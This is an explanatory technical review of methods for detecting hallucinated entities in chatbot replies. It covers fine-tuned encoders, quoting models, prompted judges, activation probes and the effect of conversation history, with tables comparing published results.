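The most direct kind of detector takes only text as input, namely the conversation, the supplied facts and the reply. It uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which depends on the tokens on both sides. Das and colleagues used the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which had already learned general patterns of language from large collections of text. They then fine-tuned these encoders into detectors by training them further on labelled replies.

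### From joined text to labels

The method has five steps:

1. Join the last four turns of the conversation and the triples into one sequence, and add the reply as a second sequence. A marker on each token shows which sequence it belongs to.
2. Run the encoder to get a hidden state for every token.
3. For the utterance label, combine the hidden states by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position. If three tokens had the hidden states (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), the result would be (0.7, 0.9).
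4. Feed this list into a small two-layer network, which decides whether the reply contains a hallucination.
5. For token labels, skip the pooling and have a small network give each token one of five tags.

The tags follow a scheme called BILOU. B marks the beginning of a false name, I marks a word inside it, and L marks its last word. U (for "unit") marks a false name of one word, and O marks everything outside a false name. The table shows the tags for the reply about *The Dark Knight*, with the simpler labels that Dziri and colleagues used in the last row.

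| | Steven | Spielberg | was | the | director | He | also | directed | *Insomnia* | and | *Inception* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BILOU | B | L | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | O |
| Binary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In "United States of America was the director", the four words of the country's name would be labeled B, I, I and L. If a swap had replaced *Insomnia* with *Jaws*, *Jaws* would be labeled U.

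BILOU marks both ends of a name, so two false names side by side stay separate. But the network can still produce an invalid tag sequence, such as B for "Steven" and O for "Spielberg". Das and colleagues tried adding a conditional random field, a layer that learns which tags tend to follow which, but their best configuration did not use one.

### Loss and training settings

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss

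L = −(1/T) · Σ ln pₜ

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability that the network gives to the correct tag for token t. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. The utterance classifier uses the same kind of loss, with one label per reply.

Das and colleagues tried training on 10% to 30% of the data and found that about 25% worked best on two other dialogue datasets. They split the rest equally between validation and testing. For the extrinsic-soft set, 25% is about 19,000 replies, of which roughly 3,200 contain an error. The token classifier went through its training data four times and the utterance classifier ten times. Training took about two and a half hours on one graphics card. Das and colleagues used the smaller versions of the encoders, with 110 to 125 million parameters, because large ones take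 a lot of computing power to run.

### Using the flags to repair a reply

Dziri and colleagues had already built a similar classifier in 2021, as part of a system that corrects replies. Their "critic", a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, gives each word a binary label. The system masks the flagged names, then searches the k-hop subgraph for entities to replace them. In the conversation about Roald Dahl, it replaced *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

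The repair depends on the critic selecting the right names. Dziri and colleagues also tried masking every entity, whether or not the critic had flagged it. GPT-2's replies then scored 18.2 on FeQA, a measure of faithfulness based on answering questions about the text. They had scored 26.5 before any repair and 29.0 when the system masked only the flagged names.

### FADE's results in 2022

Das and colleagues tested their classifiers on held-out replies that contained the same kinds of swap as the training data, so the scores below do not cover natural errors. The table leaves out the two history-corrupted sets, whose scores fall within the same ranges. All figures are percentages.

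| Set | Token F1 | Utterance F1 | Utterance recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic soft | 64.1 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| Extrinsic hard | 72.1 | 87.4 | 87.6 |
| Extrinsic grouped | 80.7 | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| Intrinsic soft | 78.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Intrinsic hard | 84.4 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| Intrinsic repetitive | 82.7 | 88.0 | 86.6 |

Extrinsic-soft errors, the kind GPT-2 made most often, are the hardest to detect. The utterance classifier missed 31% of the replies that contained them. Extrinsic-hard errors are even rarer in the data but have higher detection scores, so rarity can't be the reason.

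A more likely reason is that a soft swap leaves few clues in the sentence. A classifier can reject "United States of America was the director" without using the triples, because a country can't direct a film. "Steven Spielberg was the director" is plausible, so the classifier has to compare the name with the supplied facts or rely on what the encoder has memorised about films. It also can't just flag every name that is missing from the graph, because many of the human replies labelled clean contain such names.

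Das and colleagues instead attribute the higher scores on intrinsic errors to grounding in external knowledge. Training a classifier without the triples would help decide between the two explanations, but they report no such test.

The results differ on the mixtures. The last two columns of the next table, calculated from the published figures, show the F1 of a detector that flags every reply and the share of clean replies that the classifier wrongly flagged.

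| Mixture | Faulty replies | Token F1 | Utterance F1 | F1 if every reply is flagged | Clean replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 27.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 43.1 | 15 |
| Balanced | 50.0 | 73.4 | 88.2 | 66.7 | 20 |
| Intrinsic+ | 59.4 | 75.1 | 90.2 | 74.5 | 24 |
| Extrinsic+ | 62.5 | 75.6 | 90.8 | 76.9 | 27 |

The classifier trained on the mixture that copies GPT-2's observed error rates has the lowest F1. Das and colleagues attribute this to the mixture's high proportion of soft errors, but the mixture also contains the fewest faulty replies, which alone lowers F1. The classifier for Extrinsic+ has the highest F1 and the most false alarms. If its recall and false alarm rate stayed the same on the observed mixture, its F1 would be about 71, below the 77.7 of the classifier trained on that mixture.

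Das and colleagues do not say whether a predicted name had to start and end in the same places as the labelled one to count as correct, so their token scores are hard to compare with the character-overlap scores of later detectors.

### Why the two classifiers can disagree

The token and utterance classifiers are separate networks, and their training does not enforce consistency between them. Max-pooling lets the utterance classifier combine weak evidence from the whole text, so it can flag a reply even when the evidence at each word is too weak for the token classifier to tag it. The token classifier can also tag a name in a reply that the utterance classifier does not flag.

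Later systems avoid the conflict by deriving one label from the other. Kovács and colleagues flag an answer if their detector marks at least one span in it, so a single false alarm is enough to flag the whole answer.

### Encoders for longer evidence

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, enough for a few triples and turns but not for a long document. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) builds a detector on ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, but caps the input at 4,096. It trains the detector on RAGTruth, a dataset of about 18,000 answers, business reviews and news summaries written by six language models. The examples average 801 tokens. The errors arose naturally as the models wrote, and people marked the unsupported words, but none of the texts are conversations.

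The design resembles FADE's token classifier with binary labels. The input joins the context, the question and the answer, and each answer token is labelled 0 (supported) or 1 (hallucinated). The encoder processes the whole input, but only the answer tokens count toward the loss. In use, the detector gives each answer token a probability of being hallucinated and merges neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into one span.

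The larger LettuceDetect model, with 396 million parameters, had a span F1 of 58.9 on RAGTruth, measured by character overlap. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, over 30 times the size, had 52.7. LettuceDetect was weakest on summaries, at 44.6. The original *LettuceDetect* handled English, later versions brought the total to seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic.

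RAGTruth's labels cover phrases as well as names. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the median hallucinated span is five tokens long and that only 10.5% of spans are a single token. After a hallucinated token, the next one is also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct token. A detector trained on these labels may mark "Steven Spielberg was the director" where an entity-level label would cover only the name.

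Only about 5% of the tokens in RAGTruth are hallucinated, so a network can get a fairly low loss by labeling almost every token correct. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar imbalance in mathematical solutions by weighting each error token in the loss by the share of correct tokens, and each correct token by the share of error tokens. In a text of 100 tokens with five error tokens, each error token has a weight of 0.95 and each correct token has a weight of 0.05, so the two groups have the same total weight, 4.75.

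### Predicting a word from the evidence

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, trained ModernBERT as a detector that masks a word in the answer and searches the evidence for a token that fits the gap. The detector flags the word if the best match is poor. The match also shows the reader the relevant part of the evidence.

On RAGTruth's question-answering task, this method caught more of the hallucinated text than LettuceDetect (recall of 82.7 against 62.1), but with much lower precision (40.9 against 66.9). Its F1 was therefore lower (54.8 against 64.4), and it was also lower on summaries (40.3 against 44.6).

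One of the researchers checked a sample of words by hand. The detector misjudged 12 of 71 words that added baseless information and 32 of 41 that contradicted the evidence. The masking may explain the higher error rate on contradictions. When "Spielberg" is hidden, "Nolan" in the evidence fits the gap well, and the detector counts a good fit as support even though the hidden word was a different name. If this explanation is right, the method is poorly suited to the swaps that make up much of FADE.

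### Language models that quote the false words

A detector can also be a language model that writes out the words it classifies as false. Kovács and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion parameters, to do this. They trained it on 145,250 examples, combining their synthetic errors with RAGTruth and PsiloQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia in 14 languages. The resulting detector, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, accepts up to 32,768 tokens. It returns a list of quoted spans, each labeled with a type of error, and a program finds each quotation in the answer.

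They also trained an encoder, mmBERT-base, on the same examples, and prompted a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, without training it further. The table gives the span F1.

| Source of the evidence | Qwen-2B | mmBERT-base | gpt-oss-120b, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| Software documentation | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
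| Wikipedia | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |
| PsiloQA | 0.732 | 0.714 | – |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | 0.528 | – |
| All | 0.689 | 0.642 | – |

The quoting model beat the encoder on every source, narrowly on PsiloQA and by the most on research papers. The two were trained on the same examples, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but the quoting model is over six times as large and accepts four times as much text.

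Naming the type of error is harder than finding it. The quoting model's overall F1 fell from 0.689 to 0.585 when a span also needed the right category to count as correct. Some categories overlap, since the instructions define a contradiction as a conflict with the context, such as a wrong name, and a fabricated reference as a name that is absent from the context. "Steven Spielberg" fits both definitions, but the model has to choose one.

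Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Their detector, based on a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, reasons about the text before listing the false spans. The reward is the span F1, or 1 if the detector correctly lists nothing.

That reward gives little guidance on hard examples, where every attempt may score zero. Dong and colleagues therefore had a larger model read the failed attempts and offer hints and questions without revealing the correct spans. The detector receives a smaller reward when it needs more rounds of hints, which pushes it to find the errors on its first try.

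The next table compares detectors on RAGTruth, with F1 in percentages.

| Detector | Span F1 | Whole-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 28.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 42.9 | – |
| o3, prompted | 51.8 | – |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 52.7 | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 57.4 | 81.8 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 58.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before reinforcement learning | 58.7 | 84.7 |
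| SOPO-4B | 63.3 | 84.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved span marking by 4.6 points but hardly changed how well the model detected faulty answers. Standard reinforcement learning without hints reached a span F1 of 60.2, so the hints account for about two-thirds of the gain. The small encoder, LettuceDetect-large, marks spans on RAGTruth slightly better than the newer quoting model from the same group, but is worse at deciding whether an answer contains any error.

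### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general language model that checks answers by following instructions, without task-specific training. In the tests above, such judges tended to flag too much. GPT-5 found 71.1% of the hallucinated text in RAGTruth, more than SOPO-4B did, but its precision was only 30.7%. GPT-5 and o3 date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

Kovács and colleagues found the same pattern in code. Nemotron-3-Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, had a recall of 0.589 and a precision of 0.132, even with instructions written for the task. It often marked correct new code as fabricated because the code did not appear in the evidence. MiniCheck-7B, a fact-checking model that judges whole answers, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. About half of the answers were faulty, so flagging every answer would give the same result.

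Judges came closer to trained detectors on ToolHACE, the dataset of Ivanov and colleagues. Its error type most similar to a wrong name or date is a value that contradicts the tool output. On these errors, GPT-4o had a span F1 of 51.0 and Kimi 2.6 had 56.1, compared with 59.3 for a ModernBERT-large and 71.8 for a Qwen3.5-2B, both trained on ToolHACE. However, each detector was scored only on the examples where it named the right type of error, so the scores cover different sets of examples.

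When they only had to decide whether a response contained such a contradiction, the two trained models scored almost the same, with 90.4 for ModernBERT-large and 92.8 for Qwen3.5-2B. The judges stayed near 55. The encoder could therefore tell that a response contained a contradiction but was weaker at finding the exact words.

### Cost and delay

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) timed LettuceDetect on an A100 graphics card. The base version took an average of 53 milliseconds per answer and the large version 81, or about 19 and 12 answers per second. Kovács and Recski reported 30 to 60 answers per second, perhaps because they processed several at once. Either speed is fast enough to check a reply before a user sees it.

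A judge can be just as quick if it only has to produce one word. Rathmayr and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B whether any part of an answer was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This took 41 milliseconds on another A100, but the AUC was 0.661, compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect-large. They used one untuned prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

Judges need more computation when they follow long instructions and write explanations. *HalluJudge* (2026) applies judges to comments on computer code, where each judgement used 2,784 to 3,315 input tokens and 81 to 89 output tokens on average. Quoting models also generate their output one token at a time, so they take longer when there are more errors to list, and a model like SOPO-4B has to generate its reasoning first.

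Another practical drawback of quoted spans is that the model returns them without scores. An encoder scores every token, so a developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the older encoder over LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B partly because they wanted to average the detector's scores with those of another method.

### The need for evidence

Most of these detectors compare the reply with supplied evidence, so their flags depend on how complete that evidence is. A strict detector should flag *Insomnia* and *Inception* in the reply about *The Dark Knight*, even though the reply is correct, because the supplied facts mention neither film.

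Kovács and colleagues had this problem with their code examples, where correct answers often used functions defined outside the supplied files. They looked up the missing definitions and added them to the evidence, because a detector could not otherwise tell a real function from an invented one.

Min and colleagues' detectors use only the question and the answer, without supporting evidence. Even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a token F1 of 63.6 on faulty solutions to one set of mathematics problems, compared with 55.1 for QwQ-32B, a prompted model about 50 times its size. But a detector can often find a mathematical error by checking the steps of the solution, whereas an incorrect claim such as "Steven Spielberg was the director" has no steps to check. Without evidence, a detector can recognise that error only if the right name is stored in its own parameters.

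## How can a model's internal activations reveal a false entity?

A chatbot that writes a wrong name may still store the right one. To produce each token, it computes a hidden state at every layer, and these activations may differ depending on whether the model has learned anything about the entity it is naming. If they do, a probe can use them to flag a false name as the chatbot writes it, without external evidence.

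### Traces of known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the hidden states of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, that indicate whether the model knows an entity. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name, using a tool that splits a hidden state into a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a known-entity direction responded to *12 Angry Men*, and an unknown-entity direction responded to the invented title "20 Angry Men". Directions in the middle layers separated the two groups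 best.

The directions also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

These entities were in the user's question, though. A detector has to judge names in the model's own reply, and a wrong name there may belong to a famous person. Gemma probably stores many facts about Steven Spielberg, so detecting that the model recognises him would not show that the Spielberg reply is wrong. The probe has to detect that the model lacks a fact linking him to the film.

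### The linear probe

Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on models' own long answers, with the labels from Claude's web searches, plus some short answers to trivia questions. For each token i, the linear probe computes

pᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + b)

where **h**ᵢ is the token's hidden state, **w** is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A weighted sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the whole probe has 4,097 parameters.

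The probe reads the hidden state 95% of the way through the model's layers, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model computes this state anyway, so the probe adds almost no delay. But the state depends only on the text so far, so at "Steven" the probe cannot use "Spielberg", whereas an encoder such as BERT uses the words on both sides.

### Why "born in 2002" needs a different loss

Suppose an annotator marks the whole phrase "born in 2002" as false because the correct year is 2005. If "2002" consists of the tokens "20" and "02", only "02" is wrong. "Born", "in" and "20" would also appear in a correct answer, and the model writes them before it has made any mistake. A loss that penalizes low scores on these three tokens trains the probe to flag correct tokens.

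Obeso and colleagues combine two losses:

L = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ cᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum runs over all tokens, and the second over the annotated spans, where max pᵢ is the highest score in span s. The label y is 1 for a false entity and 0 otherwise. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an annotated span and 1 for all others.

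In this example, the probe gives the year's two tokens, "20" and "02", scores of 0.2 and 0.9. The table shows both losses for these tokens alone, before multiplying by ω or 1 − ω.

| Label of "2002" | Loss over both tokens | Loss on the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| False | 10 × (1.609 + 0.105) = 17.1 | 0.105 |
| Correct | 10 × (0.223 + 2.303) = 25.3 | 2.303 |

If the year is false, the probe has already detected the error by giving "02" a high score. The token loss is still 17.1, nearly all of it from "20", so training on it would raise the score of a token that is right. The loss on the highest score is close to zero. If the year is correct, the high score on "02" is a mistake, and both losses penalise it. Training on the highest-score loss therefore encourages at least one high score in a false span and low scores throughout a correct one.

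During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The token loss comes first because it gives the probe feedback on every token, which makes early training more stable. The weight of 10 keeps the many ordinary words from dominating this stage. It also reduces the penalty when the probe flags an error that the annotation missed.

Once ω reaches 1, words outside the annotated spans no longer affect the loss. The main tests also score only annotated entities, so a probe's AUC would not fall if it gave high scores to ordinary words, which would cause false alarms in live use.

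### Adapters that change the model

A linear probe reads the hidden states without changing them. To make those states more informative, Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters in all the layers below the probe. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W.

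The adapters also change what the model writes. To limit this, the researchers add a penalty:

L(total) = (1 − λ) · L(probe) + λ · L(penalty)

One version of the penalty is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's probabilities for the next token are from the original model's. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the adapters change the probabilities of two possible tokens from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.044.

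The table shows the effects on Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, so 50% means no change. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9 | 63.4 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-word penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4 | 67.4 | 0.894 |
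| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 0.890 |

Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty, which preserves the model's behaviour and lowers AUC by only 0.004. However, most of their published LoRA scores come from probes trained with the weak next-word penalty, which made this model's answers clearly worse. Those scores are slightly higher than a developer could expect from a probe that leaves the chatbot's writing intact.

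### Entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy

The main alternatives that don't use external evidence measure a model's uncertainty. Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The perplexity of a chosen token is 1 divided by its probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a perplexity of 4.

Measures of a model's uncertainty about the next token, such as entropy, can miss most of a false name. After "Steven", a model may be almost certain that "Spielberg" comes next, even if "Steven" was a guess. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* cites a finding by Snel and Oh that entropy detects the first token of a false span with an AUC near 0.8 but is close to chance on the rest. Obeso and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring each span by its highest token value.

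Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. For an entity in a long answer, Obeso and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. They take the text before the entity and have the model continue it ten times.
2. GPT-4.1 compares the continuations in pairs, and those that imply each other go into one group.
3. They compute −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of continuations in each group.

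If seven continuations name Nolan as the director and three name Spielberg, the semantic entropy is 0.61. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

The score depends only on the text before the name, so "Nolan" and "Spielberg" would get the same score. A model that wrongly names Spielberg every time gets 0, the lowest possible score. But the score is high after the words "He also directed" if the model could continue with *Insomnia*, *Inception* or *Interstellar*, even though all three are true. Long answers offer many such choices, which may be why semantic entropy works poorly on them.

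Sampling is also slow. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026), a detector that generates four extra answers and compares their meanings took 13.7 seconds per short question on Llama-3.1-8B. Generating one answer took 0.40 seconds, and generating it and scoring it with the paper's own probe took 0.41 seconds.

### Results on LongFact

The table gives the results on answers to 1,000 LongFact prompts, with recall at a false positive rate of 10%.

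| Method | AUC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUC, Llama-3.3-70B | Recall, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 30% |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 72% |

Even the linear probe finds far more errors than any of the uncertainty measures. Its AUC on LongFact++ was similar for names, dates and other common entity types, so no single type accounts for the result.

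Uncertainty measures do better on trivia questions with one short answer. Token entropy had an AUC of 0.94 on these questions for Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92. The test was easy because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

Asking the model directly whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination gave an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers, and training the model to answer this question barely helped. The activations thus contain information that is missing from the model's answers.

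The information in a model's activations that reveals a false entity seems to lie close to the error. Fujikawa and Sato used probes to predict whether at least 10% of the checked entities in a LongFact++ answer were unsupported. The answers had a median length of about 740 tokens. Probes that read one fixed position had an AUC of at most 0.65. A probe that combined the strongest signals from all positions reached 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.74 for Llama-3.3-70B.

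### Stopping when the score is high

A probe that runs during generation can stop a false answer before the user sees it. Obeso and colleagues tested this on *SimpleQA*, the set of short factual questions. As soon as any token scored above a threshold, the system abandoned the answer and said it did not know. The next table shows their results for Llama-3.3-70B, with a threshold of 0.5, as outcomes per 100 questions.

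| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21.2 | 54.9 | 23.9 |
| With the probe | 9.6 | 9.5 | 80.9 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones. Across the five models Obeso and colleagues tested, the loss of correct answers ranged from 46% to 71%. They conclude that this loss is too high for practical use.

The rule would be even less practical for long answers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) counted about 63 checkable entities per answer from Gemma-3-12B. At a false positive rate of 10% per entity, a completely correct answer with that many entities would almost always trigger a stop.

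### Correcting the entity instead

Prasad and colleagues trained two probes on answers to LongFact++ prompts, with labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. One probe finds where each entity begins and ends, and the other uses the activations across the entity to estimate whether it is false. When the second probe flags an entity, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it, then continues its answer. Further probes score these repairs, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to make good repairs more likely.

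On validation data with entity boundaries marked by Gemini, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94. In live use, it instead used the other probe's boundaries and the retrained model's activations. With these inputs and a threshold fixed in advance, its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.56, so it missed 44% of the false entities.

Of the errors the probes caught, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%. The complete system, which chose each repair from 32 attempts, reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Most of the reduction (35 percentage points) came from the model making fewer errors later in an answer, after a repair had appeared in the text. The repairs contributed 13 points, and the retrained model's lower error rate contributed 10. The same Gemini setup labelled the training data and judged the results, so the labels and judgements may share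 some mistakes.

### Do nonlinear probes help?

A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that can also respond to combinations of activations. They kept the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, frozen. Their loss has four parts:

- a focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the probe already classifies well;
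- a span loss, which favours the highest-scoring tokens in a span without relying on a single one;
- a sparsity term, which discourages high scores on many tokens at once;
- a KL penalty, for versions that also use LoRA adapters.

The table compares the two probes. LongFact-Augmented contains additional long answers, and HealthBench consists of medical questions. Recall is again measured at a false positive rate of 10%.

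| Test set | AUC, linear | AUC, MLP | Recall, linear | Recall, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.689 | 0.702 |
| LongFact-Augmented | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.173 | 0.689 |

On LongFact, the 0.05 gain in AUC meant that only one more error in a hundred was detected at the 10% false positive rate. The figures may also be unreliable. The paper's accuracy column matches its AUC column to four decimal places in every row, which is very unlikely to be right. A separate recall column, which does not fix the false positive rate, lists 0.08 for the MLP and 0.58 for the linear probe on LongFact-Augmented.

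Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found that an MLP's AUC never differed from a linear probe's by more than 0.01 across three models and four datasets. The study was small, with at most 400 items per dataset, and tested detection on whole answers supplied by benchmarks. Still, the loss function may matter more than the architecture, since removing the focal loss lowered the AUC of Liang and Wang's detector by 0.37.

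The best layer is also unsettled. Liang and Wang used an automatic search, which selected layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. On the same model, Aiersilan's linear probes did best at layers 13 to 17 for the three natural-language datasets. These layers are all well below layer 30, which Obeso and colleagues used.

### When a false answer resembles recall

A probe can work only if the model's activations differ between true and false answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true. Texts often mention Barack Obama together with Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he taught law.

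Cheang and colleagues separated association-driven errors from plain guesses by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its prediction changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. For LLaMA-3-8B, existing detection methods had an AUC of about 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on association-driven ones.

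Association-driven errors made up 16% of all the model's errors, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. The higher share matters for chatbots that discuss famous films, which might name a film's leading actor as its director. Cheang and colleagues studied short completions, so the share may differ in long answers.

### Access, evidence and conversation

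Probes need the model's activations, which companies do not expose when they offer a model only through an online service, so only the company can probe that model. Customers could instead pass the finished text through an open model and probe that one, which requires a second computation. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) develops this approach for marking false spans. The detector in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* needs no activations from the chatbot and has an AUC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, but it needs the source document.

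Obeso and colleagues' labels also mark factuality, not faithfulness to the supplied knowledge, so even a perfect probe trained on them would not flag a true reply that contradicted that knowledge.

Other internal signals may suit grounded dialogue better. When Aiersilan supplied the relevant knowledge with each question, the spread of the model's attention in its first layer separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94. Attention was more concentrated when the knowledge supported the answer. The signal was much weaker on datasets that didn't supply this knowledge. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes specifically for grounded tasks such as summarisation.

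Finally, the probes were trained on answers to single requests. Obeso and colleagues cite multi-turn medical consultations as an example of chatbot use, but removed all multi-turn conversations from their medical test set.

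## How does the earlier conversation affect detection?

A standalone answer usually names its subject, but a reply in a conversation may refer to it only as "he" or "it". The facts needed to check the reply may also appear several turns earlier.

In a practice example that Das and colleagues gave their annotators, a user asks about the Indian cricketer Gautam Gambhir. The chatbot replies that it doesn't know anything about him, that it prefers tennis, and that one of its favourite players is Gautam Gambhir. A detector given only the reply cannot determine who "him" is, so it would need outside information that Gambhir doesn't play tennis to catch the error. The user's question makes clear that "him" is Gambhir, which means the reply contradicts itself.

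### When one false entity supports another

Earlier turns can also hide an error. Suppose a user asks whether Leonardo DiCaprio has ever played a criminal, and the chatbot correctly says that he has. The user then asks for the title of his film about stealing secrets from people's dreams, and the chatbot answers *Catch Me If You Can* instead of *Inception*. When the user next asks who directed it, the chatbot answers Steven Spielberg, who directed *Catch Me If You Can* but not *Inception*.

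Spielberg directed *Catch Me If You Can*, so the third answer is consistent with the second. But the user meant a different film, which Christopher Nolan directed, so the third answer is still wrong. Whether a detector catches the error depends on what other input it gets besides that answer.

| Other input | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The detector cannot tell which film "it" is |
| The conversation | The answer looks consistent |
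| The conversation and facts about *Catch Me If You Can* | The facts support the answer |
| The conversation and facts about *Inception* | The detector can flag "Steven Spielberg" |

The case in the third row is a particular risk in grounded dialogue, because a system that looks up facts about the last film mentioned will retrieve a true triple that supports a wrong answer.

Annotators could reasonably disagree about the label too, since the answer is true of the film just named. Under the detection prompt in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, the detector identifies the earliest turn that contains a hallucination and marks the errors it causes as "propagation". Here the film title is the root error and the director is propagation.

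Chatbots seem to build on their own mistakes. *MM-Snowball* (2026), which studies models that discuss images, describes their tendency to treat their earlier replies as true. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) inserted errors into conversations and found that errors relevant to the question damaged later answers the most. Hallucination rates also rose in later turns on Fan and colleagues' citation tasks.

### FADE's corrupted histories

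Das and colleagues built two sets of FADE to imitate this problem. They swapped entities in at least half of the last k turns before a reply and made either an extrinsic or an intrinsic swap in the reply itself. They don't report the value of k.

The hard sets, whose histories are clean, offer the closest comparison. Each hard set has almost the same number of perturbed replies as its history-corrupted counterpart, which suggests that the two contain nearly the same false replies. XLNet was the best encoder on all four sets, with these scores in percentages:

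| Swap in the reply | History | Token F1 | Utterance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | Clean | 72.1 | 87.4 |
| Extrinsic | Corrupted | 72.4 | 88.1 |
| Intrinsic | Clean | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Intrinsic | Corrupted | 83.7 | 91.3 |

With one encoder, corrupting the history changed every score by less than one point. The other encoders' scores changed more on extrinsic swaps, where BERT's token F1 fell from 71.1 to 67.0 and RoBERTa's rose from 70.6 to 72.0.

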